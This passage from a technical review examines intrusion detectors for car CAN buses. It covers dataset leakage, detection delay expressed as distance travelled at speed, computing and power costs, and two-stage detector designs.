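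Each detector did well on the data its inventors had used, but none was best on every dataset. The attacks on the Opel and the Renault were identical, but the value-combination detector scored 89% on one car and 30% on the other, so the difference probably comes from the cars' normal traffic.

A poor detector can also have a high F1 score. On the Volvo data, the traffic-statistics detector had an F1 of 97.8% but an MCC of only 10.1%. This can happen when most samples contain an attack. If 95% did, a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 97.4%.

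Results also varied by type of attack. The best average F1 was 94.2% for flooding but only 13.5% for attacks that silence a control unit. The comparison puts the detectors at some disadvantage, because Koltai and colleagues mostly used default settings, and the detectors' inventors would tune them more carefully. However, searching for better settings improved the two neural-network detectors only slightly.

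The team excluded another method because correctly detected attacks and correctly ignored normal traffic appeared to be swapped in its published results, which inflated its scores. The original researchers confirmed the inconsistency, but the paper had already been widely cited.

### Leaks between training and test data

A dataset with realistic attacks can still give inflated scores if near-copies of the test data end up in the training data. Many detectors classify overlapping windows of messages. If each window holds 100 messages and moves forward one message at a time, neighbouring windows share 99 of them. If a researcher shuffles the windows and trains on 80% of them, about 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The detector can then score well by matching test windows to nearly identical training windows.

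*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, found this kind of random split in several works. Engineers in the car industry make the same mistake. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one practitioner described pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them at random, and several others gave similar accounts.

The usual fix is to train on earlier data and test on later data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured the effect on ordinary computer-network traffic. With a random split, a neural network detected 99.9% of known types of attack and gave false alarms on 1.0% of normal traffic. With a time-ordered split, it detected 96.2% and gave false alarms on 1.6%. Even with the random split, the network caught on average only 26% of attacks of a type missing from the training data,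 and the best of the three models compared caught 76%.

Splitting the data by time does not help if normal traffic and attacks come from separate recordings. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) explains that a classifier can then learn to recognise the recording session, however the researcher divides each session. The parked Hyundai is an example. A better test would include normal driving and several attacks in the same recording.

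A stricter test uses a car that was not in the detector's training data. The *can-train-and-test* dataset (2023) has separate tests for known and unknown vehicles, each with known and unknown attacks. In *can-sleuth*, Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025) ran sixteen detectors on a newer version of this dataset and on five others. They found that its tests can reveal when a detector fits one type of vehicle too closely, but three of the other datasets cannot.

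Hegde and colleagues set their detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of normal windows, but when they moved it to a new dataset without retraining it, it flagged every normal window. It did better when moved between two similar cars, the Hyundai Sonata and the Kia Soul, which share 22 message identifiers. It caught 94 to 98% of attacks but still gave false alarms on 25 to 47% of normal windows.

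Recalibrating the detector on the new car's traffic raised its F1 to between 0.66 and 0.88 on all but one dataset. A manufacturer can easily do this for each model, since it builds thousands of nearly identical cars. This is harder for a supplier that wants to sell one detector for many brands. A software update that changes the messages may also require recalibration.

### Delay as distance

At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds and 71 metres in 2.56 seconds. A detector needs 2.56 seconds to collect 256 readings from a sensor that reports every 10 milliseconds, not counting the time for calculations.

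Papers often report only the calculation time. Shafiq and colleagues report 0.0205 milliseconds per sample for detecting an attack and choosing a response. The car moves about half a millimetre in that time. The reported time excludes collecting the 50 messages that the detector examines and carrying out the response. Passengers' safety depends on the whole time from the start of the attack until the car changes its motion.

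The table adds times from different systems to get such an interval. Koltai and colleagues used the one-second window, the time to choose a response comes from REACT, and the 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect is an assumption.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a window of messages | 1,000 ms | 27.8 m |
| Calculate the result | 0.02 ms | Less than 1 mm |
| Choose a response | 30 ms | 0.8 m |
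| Brakes take effect | 300 ms | 8.3 m |
| Total | 1,330 ms | 37 m |

A processor twice as fast would reduce the distance travelled by less than half a metre. Halving the window would reduce it by 14 metres, but the detector would have fewer messages to analyse and would probably make more mistakes. Koltai and colleagues report that windows commonly range from a few milliseconds to about 3 seconds, during which a car at this speed travels up to 83 metres.

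A sliding window shortens the delay by letting the detector produce a new result with each message instead of waiting for a whole new window. Hegde and colleagues' detector uses one, and its longest delay on the HCRL data was about 1.1 milliseconds. The attacks in that data were easy to recognise from a few messages, but a small false offset takes time to stand out from normal error, however often the detector checks.

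Sliding windows also require many more calculations, so the detector may fall behind. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) sets a limit of 10 milliseconds per message, based partly on US Department of Transportation guidance that collision and attack warnings should take 10 to 100 milliseconds. But a half-full CAN bus at 500,000 bits per second carries about 2,000 messages a second. A detector that processed messages one at a time, taking 10 milliseconds each, would handle only 100 of them. To keep up, it would have to finish each message in half a millisecond or process many at once.

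### Processor time, memory and power

The motion monitors described earlier needed only about 2 to 4% of a small vehicle's processor time. Machine-learning detectors for network traffic need more, and whether a car can run them depends on which of its computers they use. *System-Level Feasibility Constraints for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compares microcontrollers, the small chips that run functions such as braking, with the more powerful computers that manage a whole area of the car. Microcontrollers can support only light checks on individual messages. Machine-learning detectors need the more powerful computers, and even there they must not disturb the timing of other programs.

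Hegde and colleagues' detector is light by machine-learning standards, but its memory use peaked at about 525 megabytes, mostly for a stored table of windows. A car's microcontroller typically has a few megabytes at most. A version built for a car could discard old windows and use much less memory, but it would still have to keep recent messages for every identifier.

Power use matters less. *Real-Time Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System for Automotive Controller Area Network on FPGAs* (2024) describes a detector on a programmable chip that also ran Linux and the other tasks of a control unit. The whole device drew 4.89 watts. Over a 15-hour day, it would use 73 watt-hours, which would move an electric car less than half a kilometre.

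Each result used 2.1 millijoules of energy, compared with 9.36 millijoules for the same kind of model on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. Dividing 2.1 millijoules by 4.89 watts gives about 0.43 milliseconds per result. If the detector needed a separate result for every message, it could just keep up with the half-full bus but not with a full one.

*Deep Learning-based Embedded Intrusion Detection System for Automotive CAN* (2024) measured how much power such a design draws before it examines any messages. A development board drew 2.58 watts when idle and 4.37 watts once the detector's accelerator was loaded. The design still used 94% less power than a detector on a dedicated graphics processor, with nearly the same detection performance.

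Tests on full-size vehicles are scarce. Adu-Kyere, Nigussie and Isoaho (2024), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of IDS/IPS in real-time*, installed monitoring software in a Renault heavy truck equipped with cameras and LiDAR. The truck carried an extra computer with a six-core Intel processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. Suricata, an established program for inspecting network traffic, used 12 to 15% of the processor. Data processing accounted for about 55% of memory, or more than 17 gigabytes if that share refers to the full 32.

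The trial showed that a truck can carry and power such a system, and the software recorded many failed login attempts. But the researchers did not measure how many attacks the software would miss, or whether it slowed the programs that process the sensor data.

That slowdown is the most direct way monitoring could make a car drive worse. If perception takes 28 of the 33 milliseconds for each frame at 30 frames a second, and a detector on the same processor takes another 6, the computer has to drop or delay frames. Nguyen and colleagues' most demanding attack slowed their small robot in this way, and a badly scheduled detector could do the same.

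A detector that normally takes 2 milliseconds but occasionally takes 20 has a low average running time, but it can still make the perception software miss a frame. Engineers therefore need to know its worst-case time, ideally measured in heavy traffic, when the perception software has the most objects to track.

### Lighter checks first, or a separate chip

One remedy is to give every message a quick check and send only suspicious ones to a slower, more capable detector. Koltai and colleagues recommend filtering out simple attacks early this way, and *CANMentor* (2026) pairs a small model with a large one for the CAN bus.

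Running a quick check first can greatly reduce the computing load of a slower detector. Suppose the slower detector takes 20 milliseconds per message. Checking all 2,000 messages a second would take 40 seconds of processor time every second. If the quick check forwards 1% of them, the slower detector needs 0.4 seconds of processor time every second. The slower detector can also dismiss many of the quick check's false alarms.

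But the car misses any attack that the quick check misses. If the quick check catches 90% of attacks and the slower detector confirms 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. An attacker could also overload the slower detector. If 10% of messages looked suspicious, it would need 4 seconds of processor time every second, and a real attack could wait in the queue. Limiting the queue would protect the driving software but leave some suspicious messages unexamined.

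Using a quick check to trigger a fuller one works better against injected messages than against slow drift. A false position that moves by a few centimetres at a time would not trigger the fuller check. LD3's comparison of lane lines with the map would therefore have to run all the time, though reusing existing lane-detection software would limit the added computing load.

Running the detector on a dedicated processor avoids most of the competition with perception for computing power. *Toward a real-time intrusion detection system for modern in-vehicle networks* presents a detector designed for low-cost programmable chips that can examine both CAN and automotive Ethernet traffic. But a separate chip makes every car more expensive and gives the manufacturer another component to secure and update. Sending several camera and LiDAR streams to a second processor would also require much more network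 capacity than sending CAN messages, which are small.

Sharing a programmable chip with other functions is a compromise. The 4.89-watt detector used less than 30% of its chip's general logic and about 40% of its arithmetic units, which left room for other accelerators. The detector may need that room later in the car's life, as its models grow to cover new attacks.
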